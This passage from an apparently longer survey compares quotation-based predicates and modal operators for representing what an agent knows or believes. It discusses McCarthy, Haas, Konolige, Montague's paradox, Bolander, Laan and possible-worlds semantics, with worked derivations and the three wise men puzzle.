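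Garrabrant and colleagues call their definition "a rather barren notion" of deduction, and it leaves out much of what the test claims are about. They count a process as complete for a theory Γ if the truth assignments that fit everything it ever produces are exactly those that fit Γ. The robot's process is complete for its six premises by this standard, even though it never produces u, because every assignment that fits its eight sentences makes u true. The standard suits their purpose because their reasoners use the process as evidence for probabilities, without waiting for it to prove each sentence. It is the wrong standard for an observer who wants to know what the robot itself derives.

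In practice, users of proof assistants define formulas and proofs as data structures instead of numbers, a method known as deep embedding. Numbers are important in theory because a theory of arithmetic is already about numbers, so once sentences have codes, it is also about its own sentences. As Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* notes, the theory then contains a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself is unprovable.

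### Concepts instead of sentences

The computer scientist John McCarthy also wanted to leave first-order logic unchanged, but he didn't use quotation marks. McCarthy (1977), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, follows the philosopher Gottlob Frege in holding that "Mike's telephone number" means the number in "Pat dialled Mike's telephone number" but the concept of that number in "Pat knows Mike's telephone number". McCarthy treats both the number and the concept as objects and gives each its own term.

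A small first letter marks a thing and a capital marks a concept of it, so mike is the man and Mike is the concept of him. The function telephone takes a person to a number, while Telephone takes the concept of a person to the concept of a number. With brackets added for clarity, "Pat knows Mike's telephone number" is:

true(Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike)))

In McCarthy's notation, Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike)) is a term that stands for a proposition, and the predicate true turns it into a formula. Suppose Mary and Mike share a number, so that telephone(mary) = telephone(mike). If Pat dialled telephone(mike), we can substitute and conclude that Pat dialled telephone(mary). But if Pat knows Mike's number, we can't conclude that Pat knows Mary's, because Telephone(Mary) and Telephone(Mike) are different concepts of the same number. Gat had to give up the phone number function to block this conclusion,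 while McCarthy keeps both the function and the ordinary rule for equality.

Another function, denot, maps a concept to the thing it is a concept of, and Concept1 maps a number to a standard concept of that number. McCarthy uses them to separate two readings of "Kepler knew that the number of planets is composite" (not prime). Astronomers counted nine planets when McCarthy wrote. Kepler didn't know that there were nine, so he did not know the proposition Composite(Number(Planets)). But he did know that nine is composite, which is the proposition Composite(Concept1(denot(Number(Planets)))).

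Quotation can draw the same distinction if we quote a sentence symbol by symbol. Haas considers "John knows what Mary's phone number is", which should mean that there is a numeral n such that John knows the sentence "Mary's phone number is n". If we put the whole sentence in quotation marks, the n inside is just a letter, and "there is a numeral n" has no effect on it. Haas therefore puts a mark on each symbol except n:

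∃n (IsArabic(n) ∧ know(John, '=('PhoneNumber('Mary), n)))

If Mary's number is 5766 and John knows only that it is six times thirty-one squared, the formula is false, as it should be. The expression "six times thirty-one squared" has the right value but is not an Arabic numeral.

McCarthy leaves much about concepts unspecified, and writes that a reader who is nervous about what they are "will have to remain nervous". For describing reasoners, the important choice is when two expressions stand for the same concept. If Not(Not(Q)) and Q are the same concept, any agent that has Q also has its double negation, so we could not describe the robot, which has p but not ¬¬p. McCarthy also considers giving each expression its own concept, which would let us describe the robot but leaves little difference between concepts and quoted sentences.

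In a later draft, *Formalisms for Reasoning About Knowledge* (1981), McCarthy sums up his position as "Modality yes, modal logic no". He translates a modal logic, in which "S knows p" is a formula built with a special operator, into first-order logic axiom by axiom. In the translation, "S knows p" becomes a term for a proposition, and applying the predicate *true* to that term asserts the proposition.

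McCarthy's evidence that modal logic is too weak comes from a puzzle. A king puts a white spot on each of three wise men's foreheads, tells them that at least one spot is white, and repeatedly asks all three whether they know their own colour. They answer "no" twice and then "yes". McCarthy could solve the puzzle in modal logic if he took the two "no" answers as given. When he had to derive them by proving that the men didn't know their colours, he could only do it in first-order logic. This supports the view that first-order logic is enough, but it doesn't support quotation in particular, because his first-order solution describes the situations each man cannot rule out rather than the sentences he believes.

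### What it costs to describe every inference

Moore objected that an observer who names sentences has to re-program the deductive system inside first-order logic. A theorem prover has modus ponens and substitution built in. But once 'p → q' is a name, the prover treats the sentence it names as an object, like a door or a number, and cannot apply those rules to it. The observer has to add axioms about PR that reproduce everything the prover could already do with p → q.

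In the proof of claim 2, the robot gets r from its premises by using modus ponens twice, but the observer's prover takes twelve steps to prove PR(R, 'r'). It first applies the axiom about premises to p, p → q and q → r, which takes two steps each: filling in the variables and using modus ponens. Each of the robot's two steps then takes three: filling in the variables of the second axiom, joining two formulas with "and", and using modus ponens.

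Haas shows that proofs get multiplicatively longer when agents reason about one another. Suppose describing one step of a proof takes k steps on average, and John wants to show that Mary can reach a conclusion in n steps. John's proof takes k × n steps. Proving that John can find his proof takes k × k × n steps, and each further level multiplies the length by k again. At the robot's rate of six steps for one, a two-step proof leads to proofs of 12, 72 and then 432 steps, growth that Haas calls "clearly intolerable".

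### Running the agent's procedure

The best reply to Moore is that a prover with a name for a procedure can also run that procedure. Weyhrauch's *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (1978) describes FOL, a program that does this. Its user can attach programs and data to the symbols of a first-order language, a technique called semantic attachment. With a suitable program attached to the plus sign, for example, a prover can calculate 17 + 26 instead of deriving the answer from axioms. Weyhrauch calls such a collection of attachments a simulation structure and describes it as the computable part of a model.

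Konolige attaches a theorem prover to PR, so his system can run the prover on a complete list of an agent's premises. For claim 2, it would start a copy of the robot with the six premises and find r after two steps. The result is an ordinary first-order formula, PR(R, 'r'), which a separate database for each agent could not provide.

FOL also has reflection principles, which connect a theory with the metatheory that describes it. Weyhrauch uses them to add new deduction rules while the program is running. Once a user has proved in the metatheory that a shortcut is sound, FOL can use it in later proofs, so describing the inferences eventually saves as much work as it took.

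Attachment alone fails when the observer doesn't know exactly which sentences the agent has. Suppose John knows Mary's phone number and knows that Bill's number is the same. He can work out Bill's number, but we can't run a prover on his beliefs because we don't know which numeral they contain. Konolige's method falls back on axioms about proof rules, which leads to long proofs. Haas instead replaces the unknown numeral with a new constant, C, and runs the prover on "Mary's number is C" and "Bill's number is Mary's number". The prover derives "Bill's number is C". Haas proves that a correct proof stays correct when we replace a constant in it with any term that has no free variables, so the same proof works for whichever numeral John has.

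Ordinary first-order reasoning then covers reports with "or" and "not". Suppose John believes that all millionaires are happy, and either he believes that Bill is a millionaire or he believes that Bob is, but we don't know which. We run the prover once for each possibility, get "someone is happy" both times, and conclude by cases that John believes it. This assumes that John makes such easy inferences. The cases can still multiply, as they did with Moore's databases, but keeping track of them requires no mechanism beyond the logic itself.

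A prediction made this way is reliable only to the extent that the attached program matches the agent. If we attach a standard prover to PR, the prover will reason by cases from the robot's premises, derive u, and give the wrong answer on claim 4. If we attach the robot's own rule, we get the right answer, because the copy stops when it can derive no new sentences. If the agent never stops, the observer again needs a proof by induction.

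Haas discusses a looser assumption from the AI researcher Lewis Creary: if one agent can show by simulation that a second agent's beliefs entail something, the second agent can prove it too, and will need at most roughly as long as the simulation took. Haas finds this reasonable unless the first agent is much brighter than the second, as when a mathematics teacher predicts what students will work out.

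An agent can use similar reasoning about itself. To check whether it knows John's phone number, Haas's robot searches its memory for a sentence of the right form. If it finds none, it reasons that it would have found one if it knew the number, and concludes that it doesn't. This conclusion covers only what is in memory, so it doesn't settle Claim 6, which depends on what the robot can derive.

The robot needs sentences about its own sentences to draw such conclusions. Konolige uses a hierarchy of languages, each of which can describe only the ones below it. Haas rejects this because some ordinary beliefs are about themselves. For example, someone may believe that they never forget anything that interests them, and this belief may itself interest them. Haas therefore lets his robot use a single language for everything, including descriptions of that language, and accepts that he must then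 deal with the paradoxes of self-reference.

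## Does talking about sentences lead to paradox?

The oldest paradox of self-reference is the Liar, "this sentence is not true", which is true if it isn't and isn't true if it is. Haas's robot can form similar sentences about its own beliefs because it uses the same language to hold beliefs and to describe them. The logician Richard Montague proved in 1963 that such sentences make some ordinary principles about knowledge contradictory. Grim (1993), in *Operators in the paradox of the knower*, reports the "current wisdom" that followed, which is that necessity and knowledge must be operators, which apply to sentences, rather than predicates, which apply to names. But operators run into the same paradox once their language can express self-reference.

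### How a sentence can be about itself

First-order logic has no phrase for "this sentence", but it can get the same effect by calculating with the names of formulas. Diagonalisation replaces the variable in a formula with one free variable by the formula's own name. For example, it turns "x is short" into "'x is short' is short". Because diagonalisation only manipulates symbols, a computer can carry it out and arithmetic can represent it. Let diag be the function that takes the name of a formula to the name of its diagonalisation.

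Now let K(x) mean that some agent knows the sentence x, and let A(x) be the formula ¬K(diag(x)), "the agent does not know the diagonalisation of x". If we diagonalise A(x) itself, we get a sentence that we can call D:

¬K(diag('A(x)'))

D means that the agent does not know the diagonalisation of A(x). But the diagonalisation of A(x) is D. Arithmetic can prove by calculation that diag('A(x)') = 'D', and the ordinary rule for equality then lets us replace one term with the other:

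D ↔ ¬K('D')

D contains a description of a calculation whose result is the name of D. It doesn't contain the name itself, because that would make D longer than itself.

The construction works for any property that the language can express. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula γ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence β such that arithmetic proves β ↔ γ('β'). Very little arithmetic is enough. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, proves the lemma in a version of Q, a theory with addition and multiplication but no induction.

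### The contradiction, line by line

Two principles about K now lead to a contradiction. The first is that K is truthful: K('φ') → φ for every sentence φ. The second is that K applies to every theorem, so that whenever our theory proves φ, it also proves K('φ'). Modal logicians call this second principle necessitation. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, gives a short derivation:

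1. D ↔ ¬K('D'), by the diagonal lemma.
2. K('D') → D, because K is truthful.
3. K('D') → ¬K('D'), from 1 and 2.
4. ¬K('D'), from 3.
5. D, from 1 and 4.
6. K('D'), from 5, because K applies to every theorem.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Up to line 5, the proof shows only that D is true and the agent doesn't know it, which is surprising but not contradictory. Bolander points out that a second agent can know D, since D is only about what the first agent knows. The contradiction comes from line 6, which assumes that the first agent can follow the proof too.

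In 1960, David Kaplan and Montague published a paradox of this kind, now known as the Knower, using a slightly different sentence from D. As Lindstrom and Rabinowicz (1988) explain, they were reconstructing the puzzle of the surprise examination as a variant of the Liar. In that puzzle, a teacher announces that there will be an examination next week, on a day that the pupils will not know in advance. The pupils argue that it can't be on Friday, because they would know by Thursday evening. With Friday excluded, the same argument excludes Thursday, and so on back to Monday. They conclude that there will be no examination, so they are surprised when it is held on Wednesday. The announcement is partly about what the pupils can work out from it, so it is indirectly about itself.

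*Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes such results as generalising Alfred Tarski's theorem about truth. Tarski showed that no predicate T in a language with arithmetic can satisfy T('φ') ↔ φ for every sentence of that language. If it did, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L with L ↔ ¬T('L'), and so T('L') ↔ ¬T('L'). The Knower paradox rests on weaker assumptions. It keeps the half of Tarski's principle that leads from T('φ') to φ, but replaces the other half with a rule that covers only theorems. Tarski's theorem doesn't threaten a predicate for knowledge, because nobody expects an agent to know every truth, but it is much more natural to expect an ideal reasoner to know whatever we can prove.

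### Montague's five conditions

A critic could object that necessitation is still too strong, because it makes the agent know everything our theory proves, including what it proves about the agent. Montague's 1963 theorem avoids this objection. In Bolander's presentation, a theory is inconsistent if it meets five conditions for all sentences φ and ψ:

1. It contains the arithmetic Q.
2. K('φ') → φ. What the agent knows is true.
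3. K('K('φ') → φ'). The agent knows each instance of condition 2.
4. K('φ → ψ') → (K('φ') → K('ψ')). The agent can use modus ponens.
5. K('φ') whenever φ is an axiom of logic or of Q.

The agent can repeat our reasoning. By conditions 4 and 5, it knows everything that follows from Q, including D ↔ ¬K('D'). By condition 3, it knows that K('D') → D. These are lines 1 and 2 of the derivation above, and lines 3 to 5 use only logic. The agent can therefore derive D, which gives K('D') and contradicts our earlier conclusion, ¬K('D').

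The same principles are consistent when K is an operator in an ordinary modal logic, where it stands before a sentence as "not" does. We can check this by deleting every K. The operator versions of conditions 2 and 3 become φ → φ, condition 4 becomes a tautology, and condition 5 leaves only the axioms. A contradiction that followed from the principles would therefore also follow from logic and arithmetic without K. This check doesn't work for the predicate because deleting K from K('φ') leaves a name instead of a sentence.

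Montague was mainly concerned with necessity, and conditions 2 to 5 are among the weakest principles anyone would want for it. He concluded that treating necessity as a predicate of sentences means giving up almost all of modal logic.

### Belief without truth

Beliefs can be false, so a predicate B for belief doesn't have to satisfy condition 2. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that this is not enough to avoid trouble. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, lists Thomason's assumptions. The agent believes basic arithmetic and every logically valid sentence, and its beliefs are closed under modus ponens. If it believes something, it believes that it does. It also believes, of each sentence φ, that if it believes φ then φ is true. Let D now be a sentence with D ↔ ¬B('D'). Then:

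1. The agent believes D ↔ ¬B('D'), because arithmetic proves it.
2. The agent believes B('D') → D, because it trusts its own beliefs.
3. So the agent believes ¬B('D'), which follows from these two.
4. So the agent believes D, by line 1.
5. So the agent believes B('D'), because it is aware of its beliefs.

Lines 3 and 5 give the agent contradictory beliefs. Since it also believes every valid sentence and uses modus ponens, it believes every sentence. Thomason's assumptions leave our theory of the agent consistent, but they make the agent useless because its beliefs no longer distinguish one sentence from another.

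Bolander proves a similar result without assuming self-trust. Assume instead that the agent never believes both a sentence and its negation, and that it is aware of both what it believes and what it does not. Suppose it believes D. Then it believes ¬B('D'), by the equivalence, and B('D'), by awareness of its own beliefs. Those beliefs contradict each other, so it doesn't believe D. But then it is aware of not believing D, so it believes ¬B('D'), and therefore believes D. This time the contradiction is in our theory, although we have assumed nothing about whether the agent's beliefs are true.

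| Assumption, for all sentences φ and ψ | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
|---|---|---|---|
| K('φ') → φ | yes | no | no |
| K('K('φ') → φ') | yes | yes | no |
| K applies to logic and basic arithmetic | yes | yes | yes |
| K('φ → ψ') → (K('φ') → K('ψ')) | yes | yes | yes |
| K('φ') → K('K('φ')') | no | yes | yes |
| ¬K('φ') → K('¬K('φ')') | no | no | yes |
| ¬(K('φ') ∧ K('¬φ')) | no | no | yes |
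| Result | theory inconsistent | agent believes everything | theory inconsistent |

Perlis traces the trouble to beliefs about all of one's own beliefs. If an agent has exactly two beliefs and then comes to believe that it has exactly two, it has three, and the new one is false. If it instead comes to believe that it has at least two, the new belief is true. Whether an agent can safely adopt a true description of its beliefs therefore depends on whether the description stays true once the agent believes it.

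### A paradox nobody intended

It is tempting to dismiss D as a logician's trick that no practical program would ever consider. Bolander's answer is an example in which a robot contradicts itself while admitting ignorance. The robot stacks blocks, and a user asks it to put the striped block on the dotted one. The robot has no information about a striped block, so it should notice this and ask where the block is. Let About(x, striped) mean that the sentence x contains the word "striped". The robot's admission is then the sentence N:

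∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬K(x))

Suppose the robot knows N and K is truthful. Then N is true, so the robot knows no sentence that contains "striped". But N contains "striped", so the robot doesn't know N.

This argument uses only truthfulness, a fact about spelling and an ordinary remark that happens to apply to itself, without the diagonal lemma or necessitation. Bolander goes on to give a better definition of "about" that would remove this particular contradiction. But the example shows that a designer can't avoid the problem just by not writing sentences like D.

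### Restricting the axioms to regular sentences

Montague's argument depends on how he turns modal logic into a first-order theory. The modal axiom Kφ → φ is a schema, with one instance for each φ in the modal language. Montague rewrites it as K('φ') → φ and lets φ be any sentence of the first-order language. That language has variables for sentences and a function like diag, so the new schema also covers sentences, such as D, that have no counterpart in the modal language.

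Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proposed in 1988 to translate each modal sentence separately. The translation works from the inside out, replacing each Kφ with K applied to the name of φ's translation. For example, K(Kp → p) becomes K('K('p') → p'). Des Rivières and Levesque call sentences of this kind regular. In Bolander's definition, every formula without K is regular, the usual connectives and quantifiers build regular formulas from regular ones, and K('φ') is regular if φ is. In a regular sentence, K therefore never applies to a variable or to a description like diag('A(x)'). The axiom schemas then apply only to regular sentences.

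This translation turns a modal proof into a first-order proof, because each axiom in the proof becomes an instance of the restricted schema and each use of modus ponens is still a use of modus ponens.

With this restriction, both Montague's and Thomason's sets of principles are consistent. To see why, take any situation in which the modal axioms are true of an agent. Let the predicate K apply to the name of each regular sentence whose modal original the agent knows, and to nothing else. Every regular sentence is then true exactly when its original is. All the restricted axioms are therefore true, so they can't lead to a contradiction. D still exists, and it is true because K doesn't apply to it, but it isn't regular, so no axiom requires the agent to know it.

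Sentences that aren't regular stay in the language, but the principles about knowledge no longer cover them. If the agent knows the sentence N about the striped block, we can't use truthfulness to conclude that N is true. The same applies to "Bill knows something that John doesn't", "I have no contradictory beliefs" and every other sentence that quantifies over what someone knows. Bolander finds that only three of eight sample sentences are regular, and a modal operator could express those three anyway. He objects that limiting the principles to regular sentences gives up the main reason for using a predicate.

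Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus (1998) extended the result to some sentences that do quantify over beliefs, such as "the system says only what it takes to be true". They added special variables and a predicate P for the sentences those variables range over. Bolander notes that their theorem, as they state it, guarantees less than they intended. None of their axioms requires P to apply to anything, and if P applies to nothing, the new sentences are trivially true or false.

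### Modal logics that can talk about themselves

Perlis replies to Montague that the comparison between predicates and operators is unfair, because Montague's first-order theory can refer to its own sentences and the modal logics he compares it with cannot. Perlis thinks a language for everyday reasoning needs this ability. People say things like "If you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr Smith', I would have understood", which names an expression and describes a change to it.

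He therefore adds this ability to S5, a standard modal logic in which Know is an operator. The extended language has names for its sentences, a substitution function and a predicate True. Because of Tarski's theorem, True('φ') ↔ φ can't hold for every sentence φ. Perlis uses a restricted version of this equivalence that treats sentences differently if they contain a negation directly in front of True, and this version is consistent in ordinary first-order logic.

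Know(x) is still ungrammatical, because x is a term, but Know True(x) is not. That is enough to rebuild the paradox:

1. As with D, substitution gives a sentence E with E ↔ ¬Know True('E').
2. In E, the negation is in front of Know, not True, so the restriction doesn't matter and True('E') ↔ E.
3. The agent knows this equivalence, by necessitation, so Know True('E') ↔ Know E.
4. Hence E ↔ ¬Know E, and the contradiction follows as before.

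Line 3 assumes that necessitation covers theorems about names and truth as well as purely modal ones. A defender of operators could reject this assumption, but a defender of predicates can avoid Montague's theorem in the same way, by limiting what the agent knows about its own language. Operators therefore still have no advantage here.

Perlis's second argument uses no names. It adds an operator Sub, where Sub(P, Q, A) is equivalent to the result of replacing every A in P except the last with Q. For any sentence P, the formula Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P) is then equivalent to its own negation. The contradiction comes from Sub, which both describes a substitution and asserts the result, and so acts as an unrestricted truth predicate. Because the contradiction doesn't involve Know, this argument is weaker evidence about knowledge.

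Perlis's own remedy assigns the two troublesome principles to different predicates. Belief means provability in the agent's theory, so it applies to every theorem, but the theory doesn't assume that all beliefs are true. Knowledge is true belief, which is also Konolige's definition, so everything known is true, but knowledge doesn't apply to every theorem. Perlis proves that a theory with both predicates is consistent. For an ordinary sentence such as "the cat is on the mat", the theory proves that the agent knows that the cat is or isn't on the mat, but it doesn't prove the corresponding claim for a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not believe this sentence".

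### Later defences of the predicate

Bolander defends the predicate treatment because of what it can express. Only a predicate can apply to a variable, as in "some of my beliefs are false" or "Alice knows everything I know about skiing". With one predicate for knowledge and some arithmetic, an agent can also define new notions as it needs them, such as common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a modal logic, each such notion needs its own operator and axioms.

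Bolander looks for a more precise test than regularity, one that keeps these sentences but avoids the paradoxes. He draws a graph with a point for each sentence and arrows from each sentence to the sentences it refers to, to its parts and to its instances. From K('¬K('r')') the arrows lead to ¬K('r'), K('r') and finally r, where they stop. From D they lead through ¬K('D') and K('D') back to D. Bolander counts a sentence as self-referential if it lies on such a loop. The designer can then exclude sentences on loops from the axioms, or keep them and weaken the logic. Bolander proves consistency for sets of sentences considerably larger than the set of regular sentences.

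In work from 2014 and 2015 that Laan discusses in detail, Johannes Stern instead names each sentence with a separate quotation name, which is not a number, rather than with its code number as Montague does. The language still contains arithmetic, and the diagonal lemma still holds for the code numbers, but K is about the sentences that the quotation names stand for. Since no function like diag operates on those names, nobody can construct a D with D ↔ ¬K('D'). K can then be truthful, apply to every theorem and satisfy the other principles of propositional modal logic. Stern's stated aim was only to rebut Montague's claim that virtually all of modal logic must be abandoned.

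The first of Laan's two objections is that Stern's intended interpretation is about sentences, which do have the structure that diagonalisation needs. Stern's theory is consistent only if we don't add certain truths about sentences.

The second objection concerns claims about particular things, such as "the robot knows, of this door, that it is locked". For these, Laan uses a predicate Sat(x, y), meaning that the agent knows the formula named x to be true of the thing y. Let n be the name of the formula ¬Sat(x, x). If Sat is truthful, then Sat(n, n) implies ¬Sat(n, n), so we can prove ¬Sat(n, n). But ¬Sat(n, n) is the formula applied to its own name, so necessitation gives Sat(n, n), a contradiction. The proof needs quotation names but neither arithmetic nor the diagonal lemma. Stern's method therefore prevents paradox for claims about whole sentences but not for claims about particular things.

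Laan still thinks it wrong to abandon predicates. The six-line derivation uses truthfulness, necessitation, the diagonal lemma and classical logic. The paradox shows that we have to give up some instances of at least one of these four, but not which one. Laan adds that a modest change of logic doesn't help, because the derivation also works in intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is true or false.

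Laan thinks the choice between operator and predicate should depend on what a notion is about. An operator suits "it is physically necessary that", because laws of nature are about the world. Laan's main example of a notion about language comes from the philosopher Øystein Linnebo's account of mathematics, which relies on a kind of possibility that concerns how we could interpret our words. Laan argues that this notion should be formalised as a predicate, and shows that Linnebo's principles then become inconsistent. Laan blames Linnebo's account rather than the predicate, because changing to an operator would only hide the problem.

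### What this means for operators and predicates

Montague's theorem does not show that knowledge has to be an operator. Des Rivières and Levesque's translation makes a predicate as safe as an operator for sentences that a modal logic can express. A basic modal logic also has no axioms for sentences that refer to themselves or quantify over beliefs, because it can't express them. If we extend it so that it can, Perlis's proof applies.

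Operators do have a practical advantage. The grammar of a modal logic excludes sentences like D, so its users can apply each axiom to every sentence they can write. Users of a predicate have to decide which sentences the axioms cover and then prove that the result is consistent. This work is worthwhile only if they need to express claims that an operator can't.

An observer of the example robot needs to make such claims. Claim 5, that everything the robot derives is true, quantifies over sentences. Claims 1 to 4 are about which sentences the robot holds and derives, so by Laan's standard they also need a predicate. The observer's first-order versions of these claims also avoid the paradox. The robot's own language has no predicate for what the robot derives, so D is not a sentence the robot could hold. The observer's axioms for truth cover only the robot's language, and the observer has no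 axiom that the robot derives whatever the observer can prove.

This protection disappears when an agent makes claim 5 about itself in its own language. The claim that everything it derives is true then applies to itself, and the agent's trust in its own conclusions is one of Thomason's assumptions. A weak reasoner may avoid the paradox if it never derives the equivalence between D and ¬B('D'). A stronger one has to limit either its self-trust or the sentences that trust applies to, and Löb's theorem makes the limit on self-trust much stricter.

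## What does a modal operator for knowledge or belief say about reasoning?

The operator treatment adds a symbol, K, that goes before a sentence, as "not" does. If p stands for "the door is locked", then Kp means "the agent knows that the door is locked". We write K₁, K₂ and so on for several agents, and B for belief.

The modal operator K removes the grammatical obstacle because it takes a formula, whereas a predicate takes a term. K(p → q), ¬Kp and Kp ∨ Kq are all formulas, and so is K₁¬K₂p, which means that agent 1 knows that agent 2 doesn't know p. The grammar doesn't determine when Kp is true, and the standard account of when it is true makes every agent a perfect reasoner.

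### Truth in every world the agent can't rule out

That account, possible-worlds semantics, goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book on knowledge and belief. Under it, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation it can't rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a yard but can't see it. The yard contains a hen that never stops clucking. It contains no dog, but Zoe can't tell, because the dog that might be there never barks. The presence or absence of each animal gives four possible worlds, and the clucking rules out the two without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so Zoe knows that there is one. Only one of them contains a dog, so she doesn't know whether there is a dog.

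A model consists of a set of worlds, a list of the basic sentences true at each, and an accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds that the agent couldn't rule out if it were there. The rule for K is:

Kφ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w.

The rule also covers knowledge about knowledge. Zoe knows at both of her accessible worlds that there is a hen, so KKp is true as well as Kp.

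### Four axioms

The best-known axioms for K each say something about the agent, and three of them correspond to a condition on accessibility:

| Name | Axiom | Reading | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | The agent's knowledge is closed under modus ponens. | none |
| T | Kφ → φ | What the agent knows is true. | Every world is accessible from itself. |
| 4 | Kφ → KKφ | The agent knows what it knows. | Whatever is accessible in two steps is accessible in one. |
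| 5 | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | The agent knows what it doesn't know. | Any two worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other. |

Axiom K and necessitation, the rule that the agent knows every theorem, hold in every model. The other three axioms are optional. Moore accepts axiom 4 because plans with several steps depend on it. Suppose an agent knows P and can find out Q by some action. To foresee that it will then know both, it has to know now that it knows P. Moore rejects axiom 5 because agents can be mistaken. If John wrongly believes P, he doesn't know P, but he thinks he does, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know it.

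Many computer scientists still use all four axioms for knowledge, a system called S5. For belief they replace T with D, Bφ → ¬B¬φ, which rules out contradictory beliefs. This gives the system KD45. Combining the two systems takes care. Assume that agents believe what they know, and that whenever they believe something, they believe that they know it. Now suppose an agent believes φ but doesn't know it:

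1. It believes Kφ, because it believes that it knows whatever it believes.
2. It knows ¬Kφ, by axiom 5.
3. So it believes ¬Kφ, which contradicts D.

Together, 5, D and the two assumptions about how knowledge and belief interact would make every belief knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that giving up any one of these four assumptions prevents this.

### Two names for one door

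Possible worlds also explain opacity. The robot's door d is in fact the fire exit e, but in some worlds that the robot can't rule out, the fire exit is a different, unlocked door. Locked(d) is true in all the robot's accessible worlds and Locked(e) is not, so the robot knows Locked(d) but not Locked(e). If the robot also knew that d = e, the two names would refer to the same door in every accessible world, and it would know Locked(e) too.

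The same idea separates knowing that Mary has a phone number from knowing what it is:

- K∃x(phone(Mary) = x): in every accessible world, Mary has some number.
- ∃x K(phone(Mary) = x): some particular number is Mary's in every accessible world.

Suppose John knows only that Mary and Bill have the same telephone number. Their numbers match in each accessible world but vary from world to world, so he doesn't know what Mary's number is. If he knows that her number is 321-1234, then he knows what it is, because that numeral stands for the same number in every world. Philosophers call such a term a rigid designator.

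Rigid designators limit this solution. If "Cicero" and "Tully" are both rigid and name the same man, they name him in every world, so every agent knows that Cicero is Tully. Moore accepts this consequence for what he calls standard names. Quotation avoids it because replacing one name with the other produces a different sentence.

A designer must also decide which things exist in which worlds. If every world contains the same doors, an agent that knows of each door that it is locked also knows that all doors are locked. Reichgelt (1989) objects in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief* that an agent may believe in something that doesn't exist, such as an extra, unlocked door. The usual remedy is to let different things exist in different worlds.

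### The three wise men

The operator is at its best when agents reason about one another's ignorance, as in the puzzle of the three wise men. Each can see the others' white spots but not his own, and the king tells them that at least one spot is white. If we write W for white and B for black, in the order of men 1, 2 and 3, each round of answers removes some of the eight possible colourings:

| Stage | Colourings that remain |
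|---|---|
| Before the king speaks | WWW, WWB, WBW, BWW, WBB, BWB, BBW, BBB |
| After the king speaks | WWW, WWB, WBW, BWW, WBB, BWB, BBW |
| After everyone first says "no" | WWW, WWB, WBW, BWW |
| After everyone says "no" again | WWW |

A man can't distinguish two colourings that differ only in his own spot. In WBB, man 1 sees two black spots. His only alternative is BBB, which the king has ruled out, so he would say "yes" to the first question. Nobody does, which rules out WBB, BWB and BBW. In WWB, man 1's only alternative is BWB, which is now ruled out, so he would say "yes" to the second question. Nobody does, which rules out WWB, WBW and BWW. Only WWW remains, so at the third question all three men know that their spots are white.

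Their last conclusion depends on what the others failed to conclude. The king's announcement makes it common knowledge that at least one spot is white. Each man already knew this, since he could see two white spots, but it wasn't yet common knowledge. Before the king speaks, man 1 can't rule out BWW. In BWW, man 2 couldn't rule out BBW, and in BBW, man 3 couldn't rule out BBB. Modal logicians add an operator C for common knowledge, because no finite formula built with K₁, K₂ and K₃ can express its endless levels.

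The puzzle also requires the men to reason perfectly and to know this about one another. If man 1 said "no" only because he was slow, the others would rule out worlds they should have kept. In a traditional version, the king rewards the first man to speak, and the men have to judge how fast their colleagues think. McCarthy (1981), in *Formalization of Two Puzzles Involving Knowledge*, chose the version with repeated questions to avoid formalising those judgements.

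### Moore's translation into first-order logic

Moore showed that reasoning of this kind doesn't require an operator. He lets first-order variables range over worlds and axiomatises the semantics itself. Let Acc(a, w, w′) mean that w′ is accessible to agent a from w, let Holds(w, 'φ') mean that φ is true at w, and let w₀ be the actual world. "John knows p" becomes:

∀w(Acc(John, w₀, w) → Holds(w, 'p'))

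Further axioms say that Holds respects "not", "and", "or" and "if", just as Konolige's TRUE does. Axioms T and 4 become ordinary first-order statements about Acc. Suppose we know that John knows p → q and that he doesn't know q. We can then prove that he doesn't know p:

1. John doesn't know q, so q is false at some accessible world, w₁.
2. John knows p → q, so p → q is true at w₁.
3. So p is false at w₁.
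4. So John doesn't know p.

A database of John's knowledge can't support this argument, because it has no entry for what he doesn't know. The proof is also shorter than one that describes John's inferences. Step 3 is an ordinary inference about p and q within a single world, rather than one about John's rules.

When Moore wrote, no efficient automatic method worked directly on modal formulas. A program that used axiom K to prove Kq would look for some p with Kp and K(p → q), then apply the axiom to both goals, and so on without end. By 1989 Reichgelt could list several provers that handle modal formulas directly, some of them by labelling each formula with its world. He expected them to be faster than provers that use the translation, because translated formulas quickly become long. But he found the translation more expressive because it has variables for sentences. Without them, the basic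 modal language cannot express "Nigel believes everything that Sam believes".

Every formula built with K has a first-order translation, so K is convenient but adds no expressive power. Moore kept the modal formulas as names of sentences within his first-order theory, partly for brevity and partly because of his operator Can, as in "John can open the safe by dialling its combination". Each formula with Can has a translation, but he found no single concept in the language of worlds that corresponds to Can. He compared the modal language to a high-level programming language and the language of worlds to assembly language.

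Common knowledge is an exception, because C covers worlds reachable in any number of steps, and no first-order formula about Acc alone can define this reachability. McCarthy instead adds a fictitious person who knows only what the wise men know jointly. McCarthy's axioms don't fully define common knowledge, but they are enough to solve the puzzle.

### McCarthy's challenges to modal logic

McCarthy (1997), in *Modality, Si! Modal Logic, No!*, returned to the question and listed examples for which modal logic seemed inadequate to him. He admitted that he could not prove this and hoped that modal logicians would treat the examples as challenges.

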